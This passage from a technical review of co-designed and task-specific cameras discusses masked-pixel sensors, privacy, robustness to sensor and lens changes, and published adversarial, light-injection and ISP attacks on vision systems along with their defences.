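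They tried three tasks. The last two columns compare simulated cameras, where the ordinary one has square pixels in a regular grid.

| Task | Result | Masked pixels | Ordinary pixels for similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up to 8 people in a room | Error of 0.68 people (simulated, 2 pixels) | 2 | 4,096 |
| Telling which of five lights are on | 94.0% correct (built, 8 pixels) | 16 | 144 |
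| Average traffic speed in each direction | Error of 2.3 mph (built, 8 pixels) | 16 | 112 |

The 2,048-fold reduction in pixels for counting people is unusually large. The masks reduce the number of pixels 9-fold for lighting and 7-fold for traffic, and an ordinary sensor with fewer than 150 pixels would perform just as well. These tasks are also easy and have a fixed view, and the room test used ten minutes of video from the same session as the training data. Klotz and Nayar expect the advantage to disappear for tasks such as recognising faces, which would need nearly as many masked pixels as an ordinary camera has.

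The energy result was measured, unlike most of those above. In a room lit at about 600 lux, small solar panels on the sides of the camera powered the readout of all 24 pixels and their wireless transmission at 30 frames per second, without a battery. At 16 bits per reading, that is about 11,500 bits per second, compared with 4.32 billion for the 12-megapixel camera. However, this demonstration used uniform masks, and the researchers moved a black sheet across the camera. During the recognition tests, the camera was wired to laboratory equipment. The result also excludes the energy used by the network that interprets the readings, which runs outside the camera.

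### Privacy by not recording

Software can blur faces only after a camera has taken a picture, and someone could steal the raw picture before it is blurred. *Pre-Capture Privacy for Small Vision Sensors* (Pittaluga and Koppal, 2017) gives this as the reason for cameras that never capture the sensitive details. A camera with eight masked pixels, for example, never captures a full picture. A sensor that sends only labels offers weaker protection because it briefly holds the full picture on the chip, and altered software might be able to release it.

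Klotz and Nayar tested their privacy claim in simulation. They simulated the readings from 16 masks designed for counting people, using 2,751 photographs of 100 celebrities with each face filling the view, and trained a new network to name the person from those readings. The network was right 2.0% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. They say this doesn't guarantee privacy but strongly supports their view that the readings can't be used to reliably identify anyone.

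The test covers only faces in single pictures, and people can be identified in other ways. The room camera's output also shows which areas are occupied, so anyone who knows the seating plan could work out who is at their desk and when. The experiment did not examine whether a recording over several days might reveal a person's habits. Designing the masks also required an hour of ordinary video of the people in the room, who had given signed permission.

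LightTok offers no comparable protection. Miao told the Global Times that the tokens "contain complete image information". This is plausible because each patch of 256 pixels becomes 768 numbers, so someone who knows the weights could probably calculate a good copy of the picture from the tokens.

### What a later user cannot recover

The same loss of detail that protects people in the scene limits what anyone can learn about it afterwards. Suppose the traffic camera reports an average speed of 31 miles per hour just before two cars collide. An investigator would want to know which car crossed the line, whether a cyclist was in the way and what colour the traffic light was. Eight sums of light from the whole street don't contain enough information to answer these questions, and by the data-processing inequality no later software can add it. Likewise, if a satellite sends only the label "forest",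 a researcher can't use it to count fallen trees a year later.

Sending less data can also make it harder for the camera's owner to correct mistakes. When a system with an ordinary camera misses a pedestrian, engineers can look at the picture, find the cause and add the example to the training data. If the sensor sends only "no person", they may never find out that it was wrong.

Some designs can be adapted to a new task for future scenes. The IMX500 can run a different network, and LightTok can apply different voltages. Klotz and Nayar use masks that slide out of the camera, and they suggest replacing the masks with a liquid-crystal display that software could change. However, Datta and colleagues' in-pixel design encodes the first layer's weights as transistor sizes, so changing them requires a new chip.

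A sensor with enough memory could also store the last few seconds of full images and send them only after a collision. This would preserve the evidence and still save most of the transmission energy, but the camera would have to go back to measuring every pixel, and it would lose the privacy protection that comes from not recording.

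## What happens when the camera, the scene or the model changes

In most experiments so far, researchers trained and tested a system with the same camera, kinds of scene and task. These conditions rarely stay constant in real use. A sensor goes out of production, a lens gets dirty, winter changes the scene, or an engineer installs a newer network.

### Four kinds of change

A new sensor turns the same light into different numbers. Its bit depth sets the size of the steps, its black level sets the number that stands for darkness, and its electronics add their own noise. Its colour filters matter too, because the reading in colour channel *c* depends on three things at once:

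$$x_c=\int L(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here *L* is the spectrum of the light, *R* the share of each wavelength that the object reflects, and *S*_c the sensor's sensitivity. The network receives only the total, so a higher red reading could come from a redder jacket, a redder street lamp or a sensor that responds more strongly to red.

Changes to the optics alter where light lands on the sensor. Heat shifts the focus of a plastic lens, a fingerprint on the lens spreads a headlamp's glare over the pedestrian beside it in the image, and a replacement lens has its own point spread function. When the scene is unfamiliar, as fog or snow can be, the camera works as designed but receives light unlike anything in the training set.

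These changes are all covariate shifts, which leave the right answers unchanged. A new task changes the right answers, and the existing hardware may not measure what the task needs. Using a new network for the old task is a milder change, but the network may need a different kind of image than the camera was designed to produce.

Errors after such a change can occur because the images contain less information or only because they differ from the training images. Retraining helps distinguish these causes. If a network regains its accuracy after training on the new images, they still contain the information needed for the task.

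### The same light on two sensors

A sensor swap can go wrong without any loss of information if the software mishandles the black level. Suppose a company replaces a 12-bit sensor with a 14-bit one. The old sensor has a maximum reading of 4,095 and a black level of 64, while the new one has a maximum of 16,383 and a black level of 512. The software divides each reading by the sensor's maximum but doesn't subtract the black level.

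On the old sensor, a signal of 1% of full scale adds 41 to the black level of 64, and dividing the sum by 4,095 gives about 0.026. On the new sensor, the signal adds 164 to the black level of 512, and dividing the sum by 16,383 gives about 0.041. The network therefore receives a value about 60% higher for the same light.

| Signal | Old sensor | New sensor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light | 0.016 | 0.031 | 100% |
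| 1% of full scale | 0.026 | 0.041 | 61% |
| 2% (the dark sleeve) | 0.036 | 0.051 | 44% |
| 8% (the grey wall) | 0.096 | 0.111 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.516 | 0.531 | 3% |

The error almost disappears in bright areas, so it could easily go unnoticed in a daytime test. It also reduces contrast in the shadows. The wall should be four times as bright as the sleeve, but it is 2.7 times as bright on the old sensor and 2.2 times on the new one. A gamma curve makes the offset more visible. With an exponent of 1/2.2 and 8-bit output, the 1% signal should be at level 31, but it is at level 48 with the old sensor and level 60 with the new one.

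The correct conversion is

$$s=\frac{r-b}{m-b}$$

where *r* is the reading, *b* the black level and *m* the maximum. Both sensors then give about 0.010. If the software also used the wrong maximum, dividing 12-bit readings by 16,383, the picture would be only a quarter as bright as it should be.

### One network on several phones

Changing the camera can change a model's predictions on individual images even when its average accuracy stays similar. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, set up five phones in front of a screen in a dark room and photographed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks. They ran one classifier, with fixed weights, on all the photographs. Its accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the classifier labeled at least one phone's photograph correctly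 and at least one other's incorrectly.

These figures are compatible because different phones can fail on different pictures. If one phone gets pictures 1 to 60 right out of 100 and another gets pictures 8 to 67 right, both are 60% accurate, but they disagree on 14 pictures.

Cidon and colleagues then looked for the cause of the instability. Converting the same RAW photographs with ImageMagick and with Adobe Photoshop produced 14.1% instability, nearly as much as changing phones. Saving them in four file formats produced 9.7%, even though accuracy varied by only 1.3 points between formats. Running identical image files on five phones with different processors produced 0.64%, which the team traced to differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files. Noise also causes some instability. The model labeled two photographs, taken moments apart by the same stationary phone, as "bubble" and "water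 bottle".

That experiment used an existing classifier, but Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) trained their own models in *HeteroSwitch*, using photographs from one type of phone and testing on others. They were studying federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model without uploading their photographs. They used nine phones from Samsung, LG and Google to photograph the same pictures on a monitor. Accuracy dropped by 19.4% on average when the test phone differed from the training phone. The drop was only 1.0% from a Pixel 2 to a Pixel 5, but 50.7% from a Galaxy S9 to a Galaxy S22.

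With RAW images, the average drop was much larger, between 31.7% and 56.4% depending on the test phone. Standard processing therefore hides much of the difference between sensors. Some of the RAW drop may come from mismatched number formats like those in the black-level example, since the researchers used unprocessed sensor data.

Changing the image processing between training and testing can also reduce accuracy. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on images from a complete ISP and then removed white balance from the test images, accuracy fell by 56.0%. Removing the tone step lowered it by 49.2%. Colour processing made little difference to the networks that Buckler and colleagues retrained, so the loss here apparently comes from the mismatch between training and test images.

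Both phone experiments used photos of screens, which mix every colour from three primaries, so the measured differences between sensors may be larger or smaller than they would be on real cloth, paint and skin.

### Moving a RAW detector to another sensor

In *UniISP*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Li Auto tested a learned ISP on a sensor it had not been trained for. The network turns RAW data into a picture for people and also passes its internal features to an object detector. They trained it on night photographs from a Sony camera and tested it on night photographs from a Nikon. It scored 32.1 mAP, which they describe as only 2.1 points below the plain RAW baseline.

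That baseline had an advantage, because its training images came from the Nikon:

| System | Training camera | mAP on Nikon images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAW | Nikon | 34.2 |
| Standard RGB | Nikon | 34.5 |
| RAW-Adapter | Nikon | 36.3 |
| UniISP | Nikon | 38.4 |
| UniISP | Sony | 32.1 |

The like-for-like comparison is between the two versions of UniISP, where changing the sensor lowers the score by 6.3 points, or about a sixth. That drop is larger than UniISP's 4.2-point advantage over plain RAW. The experiment doesn't include a plain RAW detector trained on the Sony, which could have scored higher or lower than 32.1, so it doesn't show whether UniISP transfers better than a simpler system.

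*RAW-Adapter* isolates the effect of colour response by using a network to change the colours of RAW images to resemble another camera's. A plain RAW detector trained on Nikon images scored 87.7 on the original images, 87.2 with simulated iPhone X colours and 87.5 with simulated Samsung colours. A segmentation network trained on iPhone XS Max images was more sensitive, falling from 57.6 to 54.2 mIoU with the colours of the closely related iPhone X and to 48.8 with the Samsung's. These drops are much smaller than those between real phones in *HeteroSwitch*, perhaps because the simulation leaves out most other differences between sensors.

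### RAWild's correction for the sensor

*RAWild* (May 2026) describes existing RAW detectors as "brittle to cross-sensor radiometric shifts". In its tests, the accuracy of a detector trained on linear RAW images dropped sharply when the colour of the light, the exposure or the bit depth of the test images changed.

Their remedy is a small network in front of the detector that predicts two corrections for each image. Black-level subtraction comes first. The output at pixel *p* is then

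$$y(p)=M(p,\ell(p))\;g(I(p))$$

where *I* is the RAW colour, *g* a tone curve for each colour channel, *ℓ* the pixel's original brightness and *M* a 3×3 colour matrix. The curve handles changes that affect the whole image, such as exposure. The matrix varies across the image, so it can correct a shop window and a dark pavement differently.

To keep the matrix from scrambling the colours, the researchers write it as *M* = *D*(*I* + *A*), where *I* now stands for the identity matrix. *D* multiplies each channel by a gain between 0.37 and 2.72, and *A* mixes in at most 5% of each of the other two channels. Suppose the tone curve outputs red, green and blue values of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.15 for a grey wall under an orange lamp. Gains of 1.5, 1 and 2 turn all three into 0.30, a neutral grey.

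The network sets the curve and gains partly from a summary of the image's brightness distribution, with 64 values per colour channel. A 24-bit sensor with most of its pixels near black therefore gets a steeper curve than a 10-bit sensor with evenly spread values. Both corrections initially leave the image unchanged, so early training doesn't disrupt a pretrained detector.

The main test of different sensors used mixtures of data, and each method was tested on images from the same mixture it was trained on. The scores are mAP at 50% overlap, and the middle column gives the best of three earlier learned methods.

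| Data | Plain RAW | Best earlier method | RAWild |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL RAW and LOD together | 60.6 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| MultiRAW, four devices | 25.4 | 26.0 | 35.3 |
| PASCAL RAW, simulated sensors | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| LOD, simulated sensors | 53.1 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| ROD, simulated sensors | 35.0 | 42.3 | 42.9 |

RAWild has the highest score in each row, by between almost nothing and 9 points. Its large lead on MultiRAW shrinks to 1.1 points over plain RAW when a predicted box must overlap the true one by 75%, so the boxes for its extra detections are apparently rather imprecise.

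The results show that one detector can learn several sensors at once. They provide little evidence of how it would perform on a sensor it has never encountered, which the term "sensor-agnostic" suggests it could handle. Testing this would require leaving one camera out of training and reporting its score separately. MultiRAW happens to come close, because one of its phones, a OnePlus 5T, appears only in the test images, but *RAWild* gives no separate score for it. *RAWild* also notes that balanced, labelled RAW data from many sensors remain scarce.

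### Blur, damage and weather outside the training set

The *RAW-Adapter* benchmark also shows how much of a detector's error comes from images unlike those it was trained on. This table gives mAP for one detector trained in different ways. "Varied training" means training on normal photographs with random changes of brightness, colour, blur and noise.

| Test images | Plain RAW, trained on the same defect | Plain RAW, normal training | RAW-Adapter, normal training | Plain RAW, varied training | RAW-Adapter, varied training |
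|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.7 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| Out of focus | 74.5 | 38.0 | 32.3 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| Motion blur | 82.0 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| Fog | 78.5 | 54.7 | 47.4 | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| Snow | 78.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| Damaged sensor | 85.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 | 82.7 | 85.7 |

Defocus lowers the plain RAW detector's score by 49.7 points when the detector was trained only on sharp images. Training it on defocused images recovers 36.5 of those points. So about three quarters of the loss came from the detector's unfamiliarity with blur, and at most about a quarter came from information the blur had removed. The split for snow is similar.

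The effect also depends on the task. Dead rows and bright spots on the sensor lowered detection scores by 7 points and segmentation scores by 23, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different cameras and photographs. Simulated rain reduced segmentation from 57.6 to 4.1 mIoU, and training on rainy images raised it back to 51.9.

Real lens errors are more varied than the round blur used in most benchmarks. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) tests classifiers on blur patterns calculated from optics, with irregular shapes that differ between colours. It matches these patterns to round blurs of similar severity and finds that networks still differ in how well they handle the irregular patterns. A network's performance on round blur therefore only partly predicts how it will handle a replacement lens.

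Software that removes a lens's blur can have the same problem. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) states that correction models designed for one lens generalise poorly to others. If a workshop replaces the lens but keeps the old correction, the software will correct for blur that is no longer there.

### A new network or task behind the same camera

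Processing that suits one network may not suit its successor. *RAWild* contains evidence of this, because its researchers tested each method with two backbones, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer. These scores are again mAP at 50% overlap:

| Dataset | Backbone | Default ISP | AdaptiveISP | RAWild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
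| LOD | ResNet-50 | 58.8 | 61.4 | 69.1 |
| LOD | Swin | 69.8 | 59.9 | 69.9 |
| ROD | ResNet-50 | 41.8 | 43.8 | 55.4 |
| ROD | Swin | 48.9 | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| AODRaw | ResNet-50 | 32.4 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| AODRaw | Swin | 34.3 | 36.6 | 43.9 |

On LOD, AdaptiveISP beats the default ISP by 2.6 points with ResNet-50 but trails it by 9.9 with Swin. RAWild's 10-point lead over the default ISP on the same images also disappears with Swin, although its lead grows on AODRaw. If a company had built either method into a chip, switching to a better detector could remove the chip's advantage or even make its results worse than the default ISP's.

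Whether a camera can be reused for a new task also depends on what its hardware measures. Yang and colleagues' lenses lost at most about five points when used for a task other than the one they were designed for, because sharp detail is useful for many tasks. A camera that takes very few readings is much harder to reuse. For example, the blurred single pixel that detects a spot of light almost perfectly cannot locate the spot, even if the model is retrained.

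### Calibration and varied training

The simplest remedy is to convert every sensor's readings to the same physical scale. Subtracting the black level and dividing by the remaining range fixes the example above. If the gain has been measured, the software can also convert each reading to a number of photons. For colour, engineers photograph a chart of 24 patches with both cameras and fit a 3×3 matrix that maps one set of readings onto the other. The fit is approximate because two fabrics that produce identical readings on one sensor may produce different readings on the other.

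Calibration equalises average values but not noise. Suppose one sensor's pixels saturate at 5,000 photons and another's at 50,000. At 1% of saturation, both read 0.01, but the first has collected 50 photons and the second 500. Photon noise is about 14% of the signal on the first sensor and 4.5% on the second, so the first sensor's image is about three times as grainy.

When Cidon and colleagues converted RAW photographs from an iPhone and a Samsung phone with the same program, instability fell by an average of only 11.5%. They suspect that phones already process their "RAW" files to some extent.

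Training the network to ignore camera differences worked better. Cidon and colleagues used stability training, which adds a second term to the usual error:

$$L=L_0(x)+\alpha\,L_s(x,x')$$

*L*₀ is the ordinary classification error on image *x*. *L*ₛ measures how differently the network responds to *x* and to *x′*, a second version of the image, and *α* is the weight given to *L*ₛ. The second version can be the same picture taken with another phone, or the original with random changes to colour, contrast and compression.

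Ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photographs left 7.2% of pictures unstable between the two phones. Stability training with matching iPhone photographs reduced this to 3.9%, or to 4.2% with only ten iPhone photographs per class. Random distortions, which need no photographs from the second phone, reduced it to 4.5% at best. The best version therefore cut instability by a little under half compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's headline reduction of about 75% is apparently measured against the network before any fine-tuning.

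*HeteroSwitch* varies the image processing and averages the network's weights during training. It applies these techniques selectively, depending on how biased the shared model is towards certain phones. On the nine-phone dataset, this reduced the variance in accuracy between phones by 79.5% and raised the worst accuracy on an unfamiliar phone by 5.8%. On FLAIR, a larger and more realistic dataset, the variance fell by only 6.3%.

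In the 2023 lens-aberration study, blurring each training image with a randomly chosen optical pattern raised accuracy by an average of 6.8% across many kinds of corruption, and by up to 29% at medium severity. Varied training in the *RAW-Adapter* benchmark also helped with defects absent from the training images, such as snow, where the plain RAW detector's score rose from 36.3 to 50.3. But its score on moiré, the false stripes that aliasing produces, fell from 80.1 to 78.2.

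### Simulated sensors and converted photographs

Engineers can also simulate sensors they do not own. *RAWild* starts from the measured colour sensitivities of 28 cameras and generates plausible new ones in between. It then varies the light from orange tungsten to very blue daylight, and the exposure from an eighth to eight times the original. It adds black-level errors of up to 2% of full scale and rounds the result to 10, 12, 14 or 16 bits. None of these steps moves anything in the picture, so the existing labels remain valid.

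The simulated black-level errors would cover the old sensor's 1.6% offset in the example, but not the new sensor's 3.1%. The simulation also adds no new noise, so a bright photograph that it darkens is less noisy than a real photograph taken in dim light. *RAWild* tests detectors on the simulated sensors, so its results don't show whether this training prepares a detector for a new physical camera.

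If the new camera is already available, another option is to convert existing photographs so that they resemble its RAW output. Berdan, Besbinar and colleagues (2025), in *ReRAW*, trained a network at Sony AI for this purpose. Because bright pixels are rare in RAW images, a converter can score well while getting them wrong. ReRAW therefore predicts ten versions of the RAW image, each with a different gamma curve, converts them back to linear values and adds them up:

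$$I_{\text{RAW}}=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,I_i^{\,1/\gamma_i}$$

Here *I*ᵢ is the version with exponent *γ*ᵢ, which ranges from 0.1 to 1, and a second network computes the weights *α*ᵢ from the whole picture. During training, the researchers also picked bright and dark patches about equally often. The converter requires pairs of RAW and finished images from the target camera, but the pairs need no labels, and an ordinary program can produce the finished images from the RAW files.

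Berdan and colleagues converted tens of thousands of labelled driving photographs to resemble RAW images from two Nikon cameras. They pretrained three small detectors on a mixture of these and real RAW images, then fine-tuned them on real RAW images alone. They trained the comparison detectors on finished RGB photographs first. All the detectors were scored by mean average precision (mAP).

| Detector | Test set | RGB throughout | RGB, then RAW | Converted RAW, then RAW |
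|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTMDet-s | PASCAL RAW (day) | 57.6 | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| YOLOX-s | PASCAL RAW (day) | 65.4 | 64.0 | 65.9 |
| SSD | PASCAL RAW (day) | 62.5 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| RTMDet-s | NOD Nikon (night) | 20.5 | 20.2 | 21.1 |
| YOLOX-s | NOD Nikon (night) | 27.1 | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| SSD | NOD Nikon (night) | 23.0 | 23.1 | 23.4 |

Converted RAW images outperformed RGB in all six comparisons, but by less than 0.7 points in four of them. RTMDet-s in daylight was an exception, with a lead of 5.6 points, and it was also the detector most sensitive to the format of its training images. The experiment supports using converted images in place of large RAW collections. It doesn't show that conversion alone can prepare a detector for a new camera, because every detector in the last column also trained on real, labelled images from the target camera.

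### Adaptation and warnings after installation

A network can keep adjusting to the images it receives once its camera is in use, but the evidence for doing this without labels is discouraging so far. In the exposure experiments of Baek and colleagues, three such methods made a classifier less accurate. The result with ten iPhone photographs per class suggests that adjusting with a few labelled photographs is safer. A shared model that learns from all its users' phones works better on the common ones. When Kim and colleagues mixed phones by market share, accuracy was 3.2% to 16.9% lower on seven less common phones than on the two most common.

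The alternative is to detect unfamiliar input and warn someone. The obvious signal is low confidence, which would flag many of the unstable pictures in the study by Cidon and colleagues, because the classifier was usually unsure about them. But a noticeable group of pictures got very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another, so checking confidence on a single phone would sometimes miss the problem.

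Checks on the sensor are simpler and do not depend on the network. With the lens covered, the corrected image should average zero, but the new sensor in the example would average 0.031. A sudden change in the darkest values or in overall sharpness could reveal a wrong setting or a dirty lens. These checks would not detect an unfamiliar object in a well-exposed picture.

### Whether closer co-design makes a system more fragile

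A jointly trained ISP may plausibly do worse when conditions change. It often chooses its settings from the image, so an unfamiliar image can lead to bad settings and leave the detector with an image even less familiar than the original. The *RAW-Adapter* benchmark includes such cases, comparing plain RAW with two learned ISPs, RAW-Adapter and Reconfig-ISP, the second of which searches for the best sequence of processing steps. All three were trained only on normal images, where the learned ISPs scored slightly higher than plain RAW. In fog, plain RAW scored 54.7, RAW-Adapter 47.4 and Reconfig-ISP 27.0.

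In that detection test, Reconfig-ISP did worse than plain RAW in 13 of the 17 changed conditions. RAW-Adapter did worse in nine, and Dirty-Pixel, a third joint method, did worse in eight and better in nine. In segmentation, RAW-Adapter did better than plain RAW in 12 of the 17. With the Samsung's simulated colours, it lost only 1.5 points of mIoU, while plain RAW lost 8.8. An ISP that adjusts to each image can evidently also handle a change of camera.

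The range of training images made more difference than joint training did. When both were trained on varied images, RAW-Adapter beat plain RAW in 15 of the 17 detection conditions, all except overexposure and lens flare, but most of the leads were small.

This evidence concerns processing, which engineers can retrain or switch off. Few tests have examined lenses, filters and sensors outside their training conditions. Yang and colleagues' task-driven lenses tolerated simulated manufacturing errors at least as well as conventional lenses did. *Robust class-gated single-pixel diffractive optical neural network with random-aberration-aware training* (2026) describes a physical optical classifier trained with random optical errors so that it would tolerate misalignment. The prototype correctly identified 90% of handwritten digits and 80% of clothing items, but these scores do not show how quickly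 its accuracy falls as misalignment grows.

A direct test would be to train a co-designed camera system and an ordinary one under equally varied conditions, then expose both to the same heat, dirt, sensor swap and new task. No results from such a test have been published for any of the built cameras described so far.

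## Experiments that attack the camera and its processing

An attacker can change a model's input by placing a misleading pattern in the street, shining light into the lens, disturbing the sensor during readout, or exploiting the way the image signal processor (ISP) handles an image. Software that checks whether an image file has been altered won't detect these attacks, because they take effect before the file is created.

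Many published attacks bypass the camera and its processing by altering a finished image file. They add a pattern too faint for people to notice, chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. A camera might weaken or strengthen such a pattern before it reaches the network.

### Fooling one camera but not another

Suppose an attacker raises one pixel in an even grey area by 2 levels and lowers its neighbour by 2. An ISP that sharpens the image might triple the difference between them, from 4 levels to 12, while one that averages the two pixels to reduce noise would erase it. The same classifier would receive a strong pattern from one camera and none from the other.

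Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, turned this effect into an attack. They searched for a small change *δ* to a RAW image *x* that minimises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)+\sum_i L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)$$

Here *f* is the targeted ISP followed by the classifier, *t* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and each *f*ᵢ is a different ISP followed by the same classifier. The first term pushes the targeted camera's output towards the wrong label. The sum keeps the other cameras' outputs unchanged. A limit on the size of *δ* makes the change hard to see.

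To get gradients for this search, Phan and colleagues trained a network to imitate the ISP, as engineers do when tuning one. Its output images looked right, but its gradients were often too inaccurate for the attack. Fine-tuning the network on slightly altered versions of the target images solved this. The attacker must be able to run images through the ISP and know the classifier's weights.

The team photographed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor and ran the RAW images through four ISPs. Two were commercial chips and two were simple programs, one that only demosaics and one that also applies a bilateral filter, which smooths noise while preserving edges. The table compares the camera-specific attack with an ordinary one that leaves out the sum.

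| Targeted ISP | Success on the target, camera-specific attack | Errors with other ISPs, ordinary attack | Errors with other ISPs, camera-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 92.2% | 28.4–39.7% | 0–4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | 93.8% | 14.5–34.3% | 0–4.8% |
| Demosaicing and filter | 97.3% | 18.9–94.3% | 0–4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 23.3–40.4% | 0–4.8% |

Phan and colleagues added the pattern to the RAW data after capture, although they call this a physical attack. A real attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the ISP. Their lens experiment is more realistic because the pattern was part of the picture on the monitor and had to work after passing through the whole camera. They used the same ARM chip behind a commercial lens and a three-element plastic lens. The attacks succeeded about 90% of the time with the targeted lens and less than 10% of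 the time with the other. The researchers think the patterns rely on fine detail that the two lenses transmit differently.

The camera stood on a tripod directly in front of the monitor, and every picture had its own pattern. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one pattern would keep working as a car drives past it.

*ISPCloak* (2026) describes a later attack, Neural Invisibility Cloak, which poisons the training data of a learned ISP so that the ISP erases chosen targets from its output. A conventional ISP has no training data to poison, so this is a new risk for cameras with learned processing.

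### Attacks with light, sound and interference

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 42 papers on the security of car cameras. They sorted the attacks into eight classes and rated them using ISO 21434, the car industry's security standard. The risk score runs from 1 to 5 and increases with both the harm an attack can do and how feasible it is. This table covers the attacks that exploit the camera itself:

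| Part of the camera | Disturbance | Effect | Attacker's distance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Strong visible or infrared light | Overexposure hides objects | Under 10 m | 2–5 |
| Rolling shutter | Flickering light | Stripes across the image | From under 0.5 m to under 10 m | 2–4 |
| Stabilisation and moving lenses | Sound | Blur | Under 0.1 m | 1 |
| Signal transmission | Electromagnetic interference | Altered pixels | Under 1 m | 3 |
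| Signal transmission | Tampering with the connection | False image data | Under 0.1 m | 1 |
| ISP | Patterns that processing brings out | Wrong labels | Under 1 m, or remote access to software | 3 |

A rolling shutter reads the rows of a sensor one after another, so a flickering lamp can be bright for some rows and dark for others. Attacks that use this effect often require much more knowledge of the camera than blinding it with light does. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), for example, the attacker must know details of how the camera operates and track the sign's position and size in the camera's view.

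None of the four ISP attacks received a high risk rating, but Kühr and colleagues suggest this may be because so few people have studied the ISP. They also found no attack or defence that considers the colour filter array, although car cameras often use unusual arrays. The security of learned colour filters is therefore largely unknown.

In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) photographed 93 street scenes on a screen, with and without electromagnetic interference that laid coloured bands over the image, and ran six object detectors on the photographs. The interference lowered mAP by 0.11 to 0.16 for four small YOLO detectors, by 0.05 for DETR and by 0.06 for Faster R-CNN. The ISP did not remove the bands, but the antenna was only about 5 centimetres from the camera's cable.

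In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated blur, interference and faint ghost objects in the cameras of two self-driving systems to measure how such attacks affect driving. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for collisions and traffic violations. Blur in every frame cut one system's score from 100 to 0.1 and the other's from 74 to 1.5. The effect of interference was erratic. The second system scored 100 in three of its nine runs with interference, compared with 74 with no attack. All the scores come from one 1.1-kilometre route, so small differences between attacks mean little.

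### Whether a task-specific camera is safer

An unusual camera may block attacks designed for common ones. In 11 of the 12 pairings that Phan and colleagues tested, an ordinary attack on one ISP caused errors with another in at most about 40% of cases. But this protection depends on the attacker not knowing the camera. Once Phan and colleagues modelled an ISP, their attacks on it succeeded more than 92% of the time. Carmakers sell many copies of the same camera, so an attacker can buy one and study it. Co-design may even make attacks easier, because designers often build a differentiable model of the camera. If that model leaked, an attacker could use it to compute the gradients that Phan and colleagues had to approximate.

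Removing the ISP can also remove a filter that happens to block some attacks. Patterns designed for the demosaicing-only ISP caused errors in 98.2% of cases with that ISP, but in only 40.4% when it also had the bilateral filter. The filter did not protect against patterns designed with it in mind, which caused errors in 97.3% of cases with the filter and 94.3% without it.

In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021) tried to use the camera's processing as a defence. They convert a finished image back into an approximate RAW image, process it again with a learned ISP and a conventional one, and blend the two results. They tested this on ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-101 classifier. The middle column gives the classifier's accuracy against attacks of two strengths that ignored the defence, and the last column gives its accuracy against an attack designed to get around such defences.

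| Defence | Attack ignores the defence | Attack allows for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 21.7–45.2% | 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 27.8–45.4% | 2.7% |
| Learned denoiser | 50.1–55.3% | 0.0% |
| Conversion to RAW and back | 66.2–68.3% | 38.9% |

Converting to RAW held up best, but it still lost nearly 30 points when the attack took the conversion into account. The researchers had to modify their method slightly for the last test, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable. They also attacked only digital files, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would protect a camera from a pattern in the scene.

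Defences often look stronger than they are because nobody has designed an attack specifically for them. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises a method for cleaning images because its developers tested it only against the attack that broke its predecessor. An attack designed for the new method would probably have done more damage. None of the experiments described here tests a co-designed lens or sensor against an attacker who knows its design, so they don't show whether co-design makes a camera safer overall.

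Changing the camera's secret regularly might make the camera harder to model. Bezzam, Vetterli and Simeoni (2022), in *Privacy-Enhancing Optical Embeddings for Lensless Classification*, describe the scrambled images of a lensless camera as a weak form of security, because attackers can learn to unscramble them. Their prototype, which cost about $100, therefore uses a mask whose pattern can change. *Encryption and Authentication with a Lensless Camera Based on a Programmable Mask* (2025) also relies on a changing mask. Both papers aim to keep images private or prove where they came from, not to prevent wrong labels. A classifier behind such a mask would have to work with every pattern, which might make it less accurate.

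Special hardware can be harder to repair after someone finds a weakness. Engineers can retrain a network or update a programmable ISP, but they can't correct a layer built into the pixels, like the one Datta and colleagues designed.

### Defences and their costs

Merging several exposures can protect a camera from strong light. Kühr and colleagues tested this by pointing a laser at a camera from beside a real stop sign 10 metres away. The detector recognised the sign with a confidence of 0.9996 before the attack but missed it when the laser was on. With merged exposures, it detected the sign again, with a confidence of 0.9895. It still mistook a building for a train, an error that began when the laser came on. The test covered only one scene, and merging exposures can also cause errors around fast-moving objects.

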